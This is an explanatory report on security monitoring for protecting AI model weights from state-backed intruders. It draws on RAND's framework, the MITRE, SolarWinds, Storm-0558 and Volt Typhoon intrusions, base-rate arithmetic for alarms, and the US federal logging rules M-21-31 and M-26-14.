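# Security monitoring to protect AI model weights from state-level intrusion

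## Model weights, state intruders and what monitoring coverage means

Security monitoring means collecting records of activity on an organisation's computers, networks and accounts, and examining them for signs of an intruder. Model weights are among the most valuable things an intruder could take from a company that builds advanced AI models. These files hold the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. Foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in the weights, and a developer that wants to protect them has to decide how much of its own network and staff to watch, and how closely.

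### What weights are and where the copies sit

Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organisation, and Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs told SecurityWeek that "weights" is a casual term for all of a model's trainable parameters, meaning everything the model learns from data. With four colleagues, they wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which supplies much of the subject's vocabulary and explains why weights deserve attention ahead of a developer's other secrets. Training turns expensive computing power, data and better algorithms into a single product, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves avoid that expense, but they need computers to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. They also need to know the model's architecture, which they may be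 able to work out from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than most of what an AI company knows. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, and a later RAND report on algorithmic insights describes such know-how as spread across code, documents, messages and people. The weights are terabytes of numbers, far too many for anyone to memorise. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the whole weights file, so a developer can give them an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights.

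A model's weights are stored in several places. RAND considers five environments: the cluster that trains the model, the research environment where staff adjust and study it, the servers that run it for the company's own use, the servers that run it for the public, and the machines of outside organisations that run it on their own premises. There may also be backups and forgotten copies made for experiments. RAND's catalogue of 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, includes less secure extra copies. The first remedy listed in the press release announcing the study (RAND, 2024) is to gather all copies onto a small number of systems with controlled access and monitoring. Few developers did so at the time, though RAND thought it feasible within a year.

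Thieves copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so nothing goes missing to prompt a search. The developer also can't cancel the stolen copy. A bank can block a stolen card and an administrator can revoke a stolen password because both work only through a system the owner still controls. A stolen model runs on the thieves' hardware, without the developer's restrictions, and they can copy it again as often as they like. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Monitoring that detects a theft afterwards can show a developer what it has lost and may help against the next attempt, but to protect the weights it has to work before the transfer is complete.

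### One intrusion, from entry to removal

A state-level intruder is a government-run or government-backed hacking group that can pursue one target for months or years. Security writers call such a group an advanced persistent threat (APT). NCSC's *Lurking danger*, a case study from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, describes these groups as well funded and patient, planning for weeks or months and gathering credentials as they move through a network. RAND points out that governments also reuse tools they have already paid for, so each further target costs them little. An estimate based on developing the tools from nothing, say $500,000 for a way into a web browser, would therefore overstate the cost of attacking each further target.

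The number of such groups already targeting AI developers must be partly inferred. In the opinion piece *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) thought it very likely that Chinese services were targeting American laboratories, citing persistent intellectual-property theft from technology firms. The shortage of public cases is weak evidence against his view, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though outsiders cannot check this.

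One state intrusion whose dates and techniques became public happened at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE knew about such attacks, since it publishes ATT&CK, the public catalogue of intrusion techniques that defenders often use to count what they can detect. The intruders got into NERVE, which MITRE (2024) describes as an unclassified collaborative network for research, development and prototyping, with its own storage and computing. Its purpose resembles that of an AI developer's research environment. According to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Hack*, the traces matched those of UNC5221, a group that the security firm Mandiant links to China and to espionage.

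Each step of such an intrusion can leave telemetry, meaning the records that machines, networks and accounts produce about what happens on them. Telemetry comes from several places:

- An endpoint sensor is software on a computer that records and reports suspicious activity; the trade name is endpoint detection and response, or EDR.
- Network telemetry shows which machines exchanged data, when, and how much.
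- Identity telemetry covers logins, sessions and changes of permission.
- Cloud telemetry is the provider's own log of administrative requests, such as a request to copy a disk.
- Hypervisor telemetry comes from the software layer that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer.
- Physical access telemetry comes from badge readers, visitor logs and cameras.

The table pairs the reported steps of the MITRE intrusion with the telemetry that such steps can leave. SecurityWeek and *Infiltrating Defenses* (Crumpton and Clancy, 2024) describe the steps. The table does not show what telemetry MITRE held.

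| Date | What the intruders did | Telemetry the step could leave |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | Entered through two flaws, then unknown to the vendor, in the appliance that gave staff remote access | Network: the appliance's own logs and its traffic |
| From 4 January 2024 | Took over users' sessions, explored the virtual machine systems, logged in to several accounts and looked through file shares | Identity: sessions from unfamiliar addresses; endpoint: remote logins and file access |
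| 5 January | Used an administrator's credentials to take control of the virtual machine infrastructure | Hypervisor: remote command access switched on outside the usual routine |
| 7 January | Installed hidden means of return and used a built-in service account to list drives | Hypervisor: odd use of the service account; endpoint: new files on the management server |
| 11 January | Added another hidden means of return and prepared data for removal | Endpoint: new files; network: transfers between internal machines |
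| 19 January | Sent data out over the channel that they used for remote control | Network: size and destination of outgoing traffic |
| Mid-February to mid-March | Kept their access and tried, without success, to reach other resources | Identity and network: failed logins and connections |

The table has no row for cloud or physical records. On rented machines, the cloud provider's log would serve many of the same purposes as the hypervisor's log. Badge records are most useful against insiders, but they can also help detect a remote intruder if an account is active on an office computer while its owner has not entered the building.

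The intruders took the data out 19 days after they got in. MITRE discovered them in April, at least 73 days later. The dwell time, which is the time between entry and discovery, was more than three months. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said that it had taken every action that the vendor and the US government recommended, and that these were "clearly not enough". MITRE found no indication that the intruders had reached its core enterprise network.

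The intruders were hard to detect for two reasons. First, much of their activity was living off the land, which means using the administration tools already on a network. This made their actions resemble those of administrators, who routinely use remote logins and service accounts. Second, they created virtual machines directly on the hypervisor, bypassing the management console, so neither the console's inventory nor the host's own web interface showed them. Crumpton and Clancy recommend comparing the list of registered machines with the list of running machines, and investigating any that run without being registered. They add that secure boot, which checks the integrity of a computer's start-up, is the most effective defence against the method the intruders used to bring these hidden machines back after a restart.

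### Four dimensions of coverage

Monitoring coverage is the share of assets (machines and accounts), intrusion techniques and past time for which usable telemetry exists and somebody examines it. MITRE's *Active Defense Capability Set Technical Manual*, a guide to hunting for intruders, uses a similar division, in which hunters sort their data sources by time, behaviour and "cyber terrain", then look for gaps in what they collect.

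A company that claims to have sensors on 98 per cent of its machines is measuring coverage of assets, and the figure is only as accurate as its list of machines. At MITRE, the intruders' virtual machines were missing from the inventory, so a report that January of sensors on every known machine could have been true and still left out the computers that mattered most. For model weights, the asset list has to include hardware, accounts (including service accounts) and every copy of the weights, including those in a partner's data centre.

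Defenders usually measure their coverage of techniques by going through the ATT&CK catalogue and marking those their telemetry would reveal. Crumpton and Clancy describe their intrusion this way, with a catalogue number for each action, so other defenders can check the same list against their own records. But such a list can overstate coverage. For MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators for Malicious Evasion*, researchers interviewed more than 150 employees who had moved material off a live corporate network, some maliciously, to a competitor, and some for legitimate reasons. They found 13 ways of getting data out and 76 ways of avoiding notice, some of which were part of other employees' daily work. A defender can record such a technique accurately and still be unable to tell theft from ordinary work. This is one reason to employ a red team, testers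 who imitate an intruder with the owner's permission, to show whether using a technique marked as covered results in someone being alerted.

Log retention is the part of monitoring coverage that people discover last, usually in the middle of an investigation. Suppose MITRE had kept its logs for 90 days and had opened them on 1 April, the earliest date consistent with discovery in that month. The record of the intruders' entry 92 days earlier would already have been deleted. With 30 days of logs, the record of the data's removal would also have been deleted, and investigators could not have said what the intruders took. The MITRE intrusion went undiscovered for three months, while the state campaigns Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM stayed hidden in some networks for a year or more. RAND's stronger claim, that most advanced persistent threats last for years before discovery, cites a study of the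 lifetimes of undisclosed software flaws, not of intrusions.

The remaining task, examining the records, falls in most large organisations to a security operations centre, the team that collects telemetry, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. Records that nobody reads are still worth keeping because they let investigators reconstruct a theft afterwards, but they will not interrupt one. No team can read everything, so software has to select what people look at.

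### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied a familiar result of probability theory to the problem. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time. A person who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. Most people guess much higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

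Now take a developer whose systems see a million sessions a day, of which one is malicious. Its detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of malicious sessions and for only 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

P(intrusion | alarm) = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

where p is the share of sessions that are malicious, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. With p at one in a million, D at 0.99 and F at 0.001, the answer is about 0.1 per cent. In daily terms, 0.1 per cent of 999,999 innocent sessions comes to about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If an analyst could dismiss an alarm in five minutes (a guess, and probably a kind one), the day's alarms would take 83 hours, or the full working day of ten or eleven people. The genuine alarm would look much like the rest.

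Raising the detection rate, D, from 99 to 100 per cent hardly helps, because there are still about 1,000 false alarms a day. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate, F, has to fall to about one in a million.

Axelsson's example was a small site with a few tens of workstations, which he estimated would produce a million audit records a day, and two daily intrusions that each affected ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only 2 per cent would be. He doubted that any existing kind of detector could achieve the lower rate and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records and the number of intrusions might not grow as quickly.

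In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships to estimate how many false alarms people will tolerate. He concluded that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false. He admitted that nobody had run such experiments with computer intrusions. The attack rates in his example were also assumptions, but the result does not depend much on them, because the false-alarm rate dominates as long as intrusions are very rare.

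The absence of an alarm is no more informative. In the example of a million sessions, a session that raises no alarm is innocent more than 99.9999 per cent of the time, but an unplugged detector would also be right 99.9999 per cent of the time. A month without alarms is therefore almost no evidence of whether an intruder is inside.

Later work has looked for ways to manage this problem. Because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules under which defenders wait before responding. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as true ones.

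A developer protecting model weights can also change the base rate itself. Suppose it has moved every copy of the weights onto a few systems that together see 1,000 sessions a day, one of them malicious. The same detector, with the same 0.1 per cent error rate, now gives one false alarm a day, and about half of its alarms are genuine. This reduction in innocent activity may be as good a reason for RAND's advice to centralise the copies as the stronger protection it allows. An outbound limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time, also helps because terabytes take longer to get out, giving analysts more time to find the genuine alarm. Following RAND's advice makes work less convenient, however. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

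### Ten chances to notice, and the way around them

The analysis so far has considered each session separately, which understates the defender's chances of detecting an intruder. The intruders at MITRE had to get in, take over accounts, explore, install tools, collect data and send it out. SecurityInfoWatch's *What cybersecurity pros can learn from the MITRE ATT&CK breach* presents this as somewhat reassuring, because every step is an opportunity to detect the intruder.

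A simple formula puts a number on that comfort. Say an intrusion takes ten steps. Each step happens on a monitored machine with probability c, and if it does, the monitoring notices it with probability d. The chance of noticing any given step is then c × d, the chance of missing it is 1 − cd, and the chance of missing all ten in a row is that number multiplied by itself ten times. The chance of noticing at least one step is therefore

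P = 1 − (1 − cd)^10

Suppose d is 0.2, so that the monitoring misses four out of five steps even where it is present. With sensors on 90 per cent of machines (c = 0.9), the defender notices any single step only 18 per cent of the time but catches the whole intrusion 86 per cent of the time. With sensors on half the machines (c = 0.5), the defender still catches the intrusion 65 per cent of the time. Patience seems to work against the intruder, and mediocre monitoring looks like good value if it is spread widely.

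The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is unreliable, partly because the formula treats detection at each of the ten steps as independent. An intruder whose methods get past a sensor once will probably get past it again. If the sensors recognise one group's methods 40 per cent of the time and an equally common group's never, the average value of d is still 0.2. But with c at 0.9, the defender catches the first group almost every time and the second group never. That is about 49 per cent of intrusions overall, compared with the 86 per cent the formula gives.

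The larger error is in c. The formula holds only if intruders land on machines at random, but state-level intruders study the network carefully. RAND's five-step scale of protection for weights runs from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For SL3, the middle step, RAND advises assuming that an attacker may have spent more time researching a system than its developers have. Such an intruder will find out where sensors are missing and move through those gaps.

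A developer might have 1,000 machines and sensors on 900 of them. The other 100 include the remote-access appliances, the hypervisors and a backup server, which were awkward to fit with sensors. If a path to the weights runs entirely through those 100 machines, c is zero at each of the ten steps and P is therefore zero, even though company-wide coverage is 90 per cent. If the path forces the intruder onto monitored machines for two of the ten steps, P is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The outcome depends on how many monitored steps the intruder cannot avoid on the least-watched path, which cannot be determined from an average over all machines. At MITRE, the intruders came in through an appliance, worked through the hypervisors and then created machines that no inventory listed, which lowered the network's true coverage.

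No intruder knows exactly which machines are monitored, and exploring a network means touching some machines before finding out. A clumsy group may well do as badly as the formula predicts, but the formula is a poor guide to the careful intruders that a developer of frontier models has most reason to fear.

RAND reaches the same conclusion. It treats different kinds of attack as independent paths to the weights, so money spent on closing one path does not make up for a gap in another. An extra, poorly protected copy of the weights can undermine an otherwise comprehensive security system. In the example of the 1,000 machines, ten new sensors on office laptops would raise coverage by one percentage point, while one sensor on the backup server would raise it by only 0.1 points, even though the server is the only one of these machines on the intruder's path.

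## SolarWinds, Storm-0558 and the US federal logging rule

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into several US government agencies through the software they used to monitor their networks, which was itself little monitored. It had hidden a backdoor in an update that the agencies installed themselves. The government responded with a rule on which logs agencies must collect and how long they must keep them. A Chinese group later used forged sign-in tokens to break into Microsoft's email service, and the State Department detected the intrusion with one of the logs the rule required. Most agencies failed to comply with the rule, and in 2026 the White House replaced it with a lighter one.

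### A backdoor in a trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold Orion, a product many agencies used to monitor network activity and manage network devices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has given two dates for the start of the intrusion into the company's network. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) gives January 2019, citing SolarWinds' chief executive, while *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) gives September 2019. The intruders placed a backdoor, a hidden program that gives remote access, in a genuine version of Orion, which SolarWinds then sent to customers. From early 2020, the intruders used the backdoor, among other techniques, against government agencies, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

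SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update. The intruders were interested in only a few of them, and SolarWinds put the number they exploited at fewer than 100. GAO says their main purpose was espionage. A National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

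The update came from SolarWinds through its usual channel, and Orion routinely contacted devices all over a network, so its traffic looked normal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) EINSTEIN system inspects traffic entering and leaving civilian government agencies, but it didn't flag the intrusion. CISA officials told GAO in 2022 that EINSTEIN had proven effective against known threats, but in 2020 nobody outside the Russian service knew about this backdoor.

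FireEye, a private security firm that also used Orion, discovered the SolarWinds intrusion. It detected intruders in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that they had got in through Orion. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive at the time, has said the first clue was an employee's login. The account had two phones registered to receive login confirmation codes, so someone in security called the employee, who knew nothing about the second phone. CISA alerted federal agencies in December, up to 23 months after the intruders had entered SolarWinds and most of a year after they had started using the backdoor.

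The clue was an identity record that most login systems can produce, and it was unrelated to Orion. No sensor detected the intruders' way in, but they still had to act through somebody's account. A company that sees thousands of new phones a month could easily have the same record and never call the employee to check. FireEye specialises in investigating intrusions, and it is hard to know how many other victims had an equally good clue and missed it.

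After the alert, agencies had to work out what the intruders had done, but some no longer had the records. GAO found that some agencies had preserved less data than others, which limited the evidence investigators could collect. Ninety days of logs, already too few in the MITRE example, would have gone back only to mid-September, months after the intruders may have arrived.

### What the 2021 rule required

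President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity called for better logging. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set out the details that August in memorandum M-21-31. The memorandum, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), cited SolarWinds as a reason for the rule. The rule covered systems that agencies ran and those that cloud companies hosted for them, but not national security systems.

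OMB sorted logs by how useful they are for detecting threats, from criticality 0 (the most useful) to criticality 3. It then graded each agency on an event logging (EL) scale:

| Tier | Logs the agency keeps as required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EL0, not effective | Not all of those at criticality 0 | None |
| EL1, basic | All at criticality 0 | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2, intermediate | All at criticality 0, 1 and 2 | 27 February 2023 |
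| EL3, advanced | All | 27 August 2023 |

Even criticality 0 covered a lot, including the creation and use of login credentials, the actions of privileged accounts, lookups of internet addresses, and much of the activity on each computer, such as file access, programs starting and transfers to outside machines. In the cloud, agencies had to log access to stored files, changes to encryption keys and changes to the alert rules themselves, an entry that Young annotated "Audit the Auditor". Records from endpoint sensors were lower, at criticality 1. The higher tiers also required agencies to do more than collect logs. At EL3, an agency had to run software that looked for unusual behaviour in every account, including those used by programs.

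Agencies had to keep logs in nearly every category for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them easily, and for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. The total of 30 months is longer than the time between the earliest reported date of the SolarWinds intrusion and its discovery. The main exception was full packet capture, a complete copy of network traffic, which agencies had to keep for only 72 hours.

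Intruders have reason to delete or stop logs, so Young required agencies to send logs to a central system in near real time, check them for tampering and raise an alert whenever a log stopped arriving. This last requirement costs little and would suit any developer guarding model weights, because an intruder who switched off telemetry to hide would trigger an alert.

### Why most agencies scored zero

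GAO checked 23 civilian agencies against the final deadline in August 2023. Three had reached EL3: the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration. None were at EL2, three were at EL1, and the other 17, including the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, were at EL0.

An agency passed a tier only when all of its systems did, so one that scored zero could still be keeping logs. One official said that his agency had completed 98 per cent of the requirements for EL1 and still scored zero. This all-or-nothing grading has some merit, since intruders look for the system that lacks logs. But it doesn't distinguish an agency that is almost finished from one that has barely begun, and it gives no credit for starting with the most valuable systems.

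The practical obstacles were money, storage and staff. Seventeen agencies cited funding or resource constraints, and 17 cited a need for more storage. One official's agency collected over 7 terabytes of logs a day and kept them for a year, for a total of about 2,600 terabytes. To comply, it would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day. Keeping all of that for 30 months would require about 64,000 terabytes of storage, or a little less if some of the data was packet capture. Another official expected to triple the team that managed and analysed the data. A third estimated that compliance would take more than nine years without more money for contractors.

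OMB had asked agencies for cost estimates within 60 days, but officials told GAO that two years was too short to secure funds for the people, licences and tools. Agencies had made more progress with endpoint sensors, which 16 of the same 23 agencies reported having on at least 80 per cent of their machines by August 2023. CISA had put $257 million from a 2021 relief act into these sensors and a related programme for tracking devices and their weaknesses, so dedicated money may explain part of the difference. The sensor target was also easier to meet, because it required only 80 per cent coverage.

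The agencies that succeeded had mostly started early. Officials at the Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited earlier work to combine their security services, and an official at the National Science Foundation mentioned close coordination with its log-management supplier and an enhanced licence. An AI developer has an advantage over a government department with decades-old computers if it builds central logging into a training cluster before it holds anything worth stealing.

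### The replacement of 2026

On 22 May 2026, OMB rescinded M-21-31. In the new memorandum, M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026) credited the old rule with improving agencies' basic capabilities. He also wrote that some of its requirements, such as storing vast quantities of data "without clear utility", were neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. CyberScoop reported that the White House presented the change as a cut in red tape.

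Agencies must now be able to retrieve logs for 12 months, down from 30 months. Vought's baseline also requires six months of logs that analysts can search immediately, though his scale requires only three months at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. Each system is graded by its lowest score on any element, and an agency reports what percentage of its systems has reached each level, so its report shows partial progress.

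The new scale also uses percentages for coverage. One sets the share of devices and software that must appear in a central inventory, and another the share of the inventory that must have logs. Multiplying the two gives the smallest share of all assets that a system can log and still reach each level:

| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with logs | All assets with logs |
|---|---|---|---|
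| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

A system can thus meet the last deadline, for Level 3, with no logs from 19 per cent of its assets. Those assets could easily include an unmonitored path like the one at MITRE. OMB has told CISA to emphasise agencies' most valuable systems in its guidance, which should help, but the percentages give those systems no extra weight.

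The new rule is more demanding than M-21-31 in one respect. M-21-31 dealt mostly with collecting and storing logs, whereas Level 3 of the new scale requires that logs produce usable alerts for at least 70 per cent of the baseline requirements and that staff routinely test and adjust those alerts.

The deadlines depended on CISA's technical guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) dates the guidance to 20 August 2026, which gives agencies until 18 November to submit a plan and until 6 July 2027 to reach Level 3. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA wants agencies to ask whether they could use their logs to catch an attack and reconstruct it afterwards, and that it encourages critical infrastructure operators to measure themselves against the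 guidance too. As of May 2026, all 19 of GAO's 2023 logging recommendations were still open because the agencies had not supplied enough evidence to close them. GAO will now judge them by the new rule.

### Forged access to the State Department's email

A cloud email service checks a token, a kind of digital pass, before it opens a mailbox. The provider's login system issues each token and signs it with a secret key, so anyone who holds the key can make tokens that the service will accept. In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading other people's email with tokens it had signed itself with a key Microsoft had created in 2016.

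The fullest account of the Storm-0558 intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The US government set up the Board in 2022, with members from government and industry, to investigate major incidents. The review links Storm-0558 to China and to espionage, and reports that researchers have followed the group's activity for more than 20 years.

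| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April to August 2021 | Storm-0558 has access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account |
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to email with forged tokens |
| 15 June | The State Department's security operations centre notices unusual access to its mail |
| 16 June | A custom rule raises several alerts, and State contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State concludes that an intruder has read six of its accounts |
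| 23 June | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that it is also a victim |
| 24 to 27 June | Microsoft traces the tokens to the 2016 key, invalidates it and clears the credentials derived from it |
| 6 September | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of how the group got the key |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |

Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. Fortune reports that three think tanks and four foreign government bodies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, were also victims.

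State's custom rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which tracks access to mailboxes. The alerts showed activity that could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before. Analysts ranked the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same Friday. By the base-rate calculation, most alerts like this are false, so the detection depended on the rule firing rarely enough for people to keep checking it. Sensors on State's own computers would have helped little, since the intruders were reading the mail on Microsoft's servers with tokens that the service accepted as genuine.

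The State Department could see MailItemsAccessed only because it paid for a more expensive licence with enhanced logging. Customers without that licence could not see the log, although it recorded what happened to their own mail. The federal logging rule, M-21-31, had added to the pressure to pay. Since 2021 it had listed Microsoft's audit logs "w/ Advanced Audit Features" at criticality 0, so an agency that used the service needed them to reach even the rule's basic tier.

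Two months after the discovery, GAO's audit rated State EL0, the same grade as Commerce, which had learned of its own intrusion from Microsoft. At least in this case, the grade did not show which department could detect a state-level intruder. State detected the intrusion because it had the necessary log and someone had written a detection rule for it.

M-21-31 also advised agencies to focus their cloud logging on customers' own mistakes, on the grounds that these caused nearly all successful attacks on cloud services. That may have been true of most attacks, but Storm-0558's attack came through the provider. An AI developer that stores weights in a rented data centre faces both risks. The most useful records show each read of the weights, including reads by accounts with valid credentials. Before signing a contract, the developer should confirm that the provider will supply these records.

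### The theft that Microsoft could not reconstruct

Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type after a major outage linked to the manual replacement process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens allowed it to open business and government mailboxes too.

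How the group obtained the key is still unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break its encryption, and assigned a team to each. The teams had to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today. Nine months later, they were still working on this. An AI developer could usefully have its staff try to prove that it would detect a theft of its weights.

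In September 2023, Microsoft published what it considered the most likely explanation: a crashing computer had saved a copy of its memory, including the key, and the group had found this file during its 2021 intrusion. Microsoft said it had no logs of the theft because of its retention policies. Soon afterwards, it realised that it also had no evidence of such a file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

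Microsoft has no specific evidence for the connection with 2021, but it is plausible because that is the only other time Microsoft knows the group was in its network, and the group was then looking for information on identity systems. If the key was stolen between April and August 2021, the theft was 22 to 26 months old when State reported the intrusion. The 30 months of logs that M-21-31 required of agencies would have covered that period, but the 12 months in the 2026 rule would not. Longer retention would have helped only if Microsoft had been logging the system from which the key was taken.

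Short log retention may have obscured when the email intrusion began. The Board heard that the group may have started before 15 May, the date Microsoft had published, and that the evidence could have been lost because Microsoft kept the relevant logs for 30 days as standard. The published date is 31 days before State noticed anything, which is about as far back as those logs would reach. However, Microsoft found that the first malicious activity came only days after the group had set up the servers it used, which supports a start in May.

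The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised the company for relying on a customer to notice the loss of its most important keys, and for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for six months. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board recommended that Microsoft's leadership consider setting aside new features until security had improved substantially, and that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logs at no extra charge.

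Microsoft had already announced in July 2023, a few weeks after the discovery, that customers on the standard plan would get detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log previously sold only with the premium plan. It also doubled the standard plan's default retention from 90 to 180 days. Storing the logs still costs money, but Microsoft can spread that cost over all its customers, and a victim's chance of noticing an intruder no longer depends as much on which plan it bought. A 180-day retention period would still be much too short for a theft like that of the key.

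While the Board was at work, Microsoft suffered a separate intrusion, which it disclosed in January 2024. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which it links to the same Russian service that carried out the SolarWinds intrusion, had been reading its corporate email. In late November 2023 the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login check, and Microsoft noticed six or seven weeks later, on 12 January. The intruders reached the mailboxes of senior executives and of security and legal staff, which they first searched for what Microsoft knew about them. According to the Board, which did not investigate the case, they also got into source code repositories and internal systems. Old test accounts belong on a developer's list of assets for the same reason as forgotten copies of weights. The security team's email is also worth watching, since an intruder can learn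 from it what the team has and hasn't noticed.

### Whether more logging means more detection

Sceptics of rules like M-21-31 object that more logging adds cost and noise without catching more intruders. It does add cost, for example at the agency facing a tenfold increase in daily logs. It can also add noise if each new log comes with new alerts and the number of analysts stays the same.

Microsoft's experience also supports the sceptics. The company presumably had far more telemetry on its own email service than any customer did, yet it learned of the forged tokens from the State Department. EINSTEIN monitored much government traffic and missed the SolarWinds backdoor. GAO measured whether agencies kept the required logs, but did not test whether those that kept them caught more intruders. The case that M-21-31 improves detection therefore rests on a few incidents and common sense.

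Still, the objection conflates storing a log with raising alarms from it. A log in cold storage costs money, but false alarms come from the rules that people apply to logs. A team can keep 100 kinds of record and run alerts on only ten. Logs also differ greatly in value. One additional log, with one good rule, exposed an espionage campaign against 22 organisations, whereas ten times as much ordinary network traffic might well have exposed nothing.

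The objection also has little bearing on the need for evidence after an intrusion. Investigators of the SolarWinds intrusion lacked records because some agencies had not preserved them, and Microsoft can't say how its key was stolen or whether the group took other keys. A developer in that position after a theft of weights would not know which models it had lost and would have trouble showing that it had closed the route the thieves used.

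M-21-31's weakness was that it required almost all logs to be kept for 30 months. M-26-14 cut the cost by reducing the minimum to 12 months for everything, although logs differ as much in size as in value. Records of logins, new credentials, the use of signing keys and access to valuable files are usually small compared with records of network traffic, and they were the useful ones in both intrusions. It would make more sense to keep these for years and delete the bulky ones after weeks or days, as M-21-31 already allowed for packet capture.

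For model weights, the logs kept longest can be very cheap to store. If a developer has gathered all copies of its weights onto a few systems that handle 1,000 sessions a day, 30 months of logs would come to about 0.9 terabytes even at a generous megabyte per session, little enough to fit on a single disk. The agency that had to log 70 terabytes a day would collect that much in 19 minutes. Servers that run a model for the public would add to the total because they load the weights repeatedly, but they do so through a small number of machine accounts with regular access patterns. RAND's security levels include their own logging requirements, and at this size a developer has little financial reason to delete the records of who has read its weights.

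## Volt Typhoon and BRICKSTORM: intrusions unseen for a year or more

Keeping logs for years helps only if somebody examines them and the machines an intruder uses produce them. Two Chinese campaigns each succeeded where one of these conditions was not met. A group called Volt Typhoon stayed in some American infrastructure networks for at least five years by logging in with stolen passwords and using the administrators' own tools. Intruders with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed an average of 393 days in organisations such as law firms and technology companies, largely on machines that cannot run endpoint sensors.

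### Five years on valid passwords

The main public account of Volt Typhoon is CISA's advisory *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published in February 2024 with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and several allied governments. The American agencies had confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. They were highly confident that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. Stealing weights is a different aim, but an intruder with five years of access to an AI developer could copy each new model as the company finished it.

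Volt Typhoon studies a target's network, security measures and staff before entering, usually through a flaw in an internet-facing appliance such as a firewall. It then obtains an administrator's password and connects through the victim's own remote-access service, and it rarely uses malware after that. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts.

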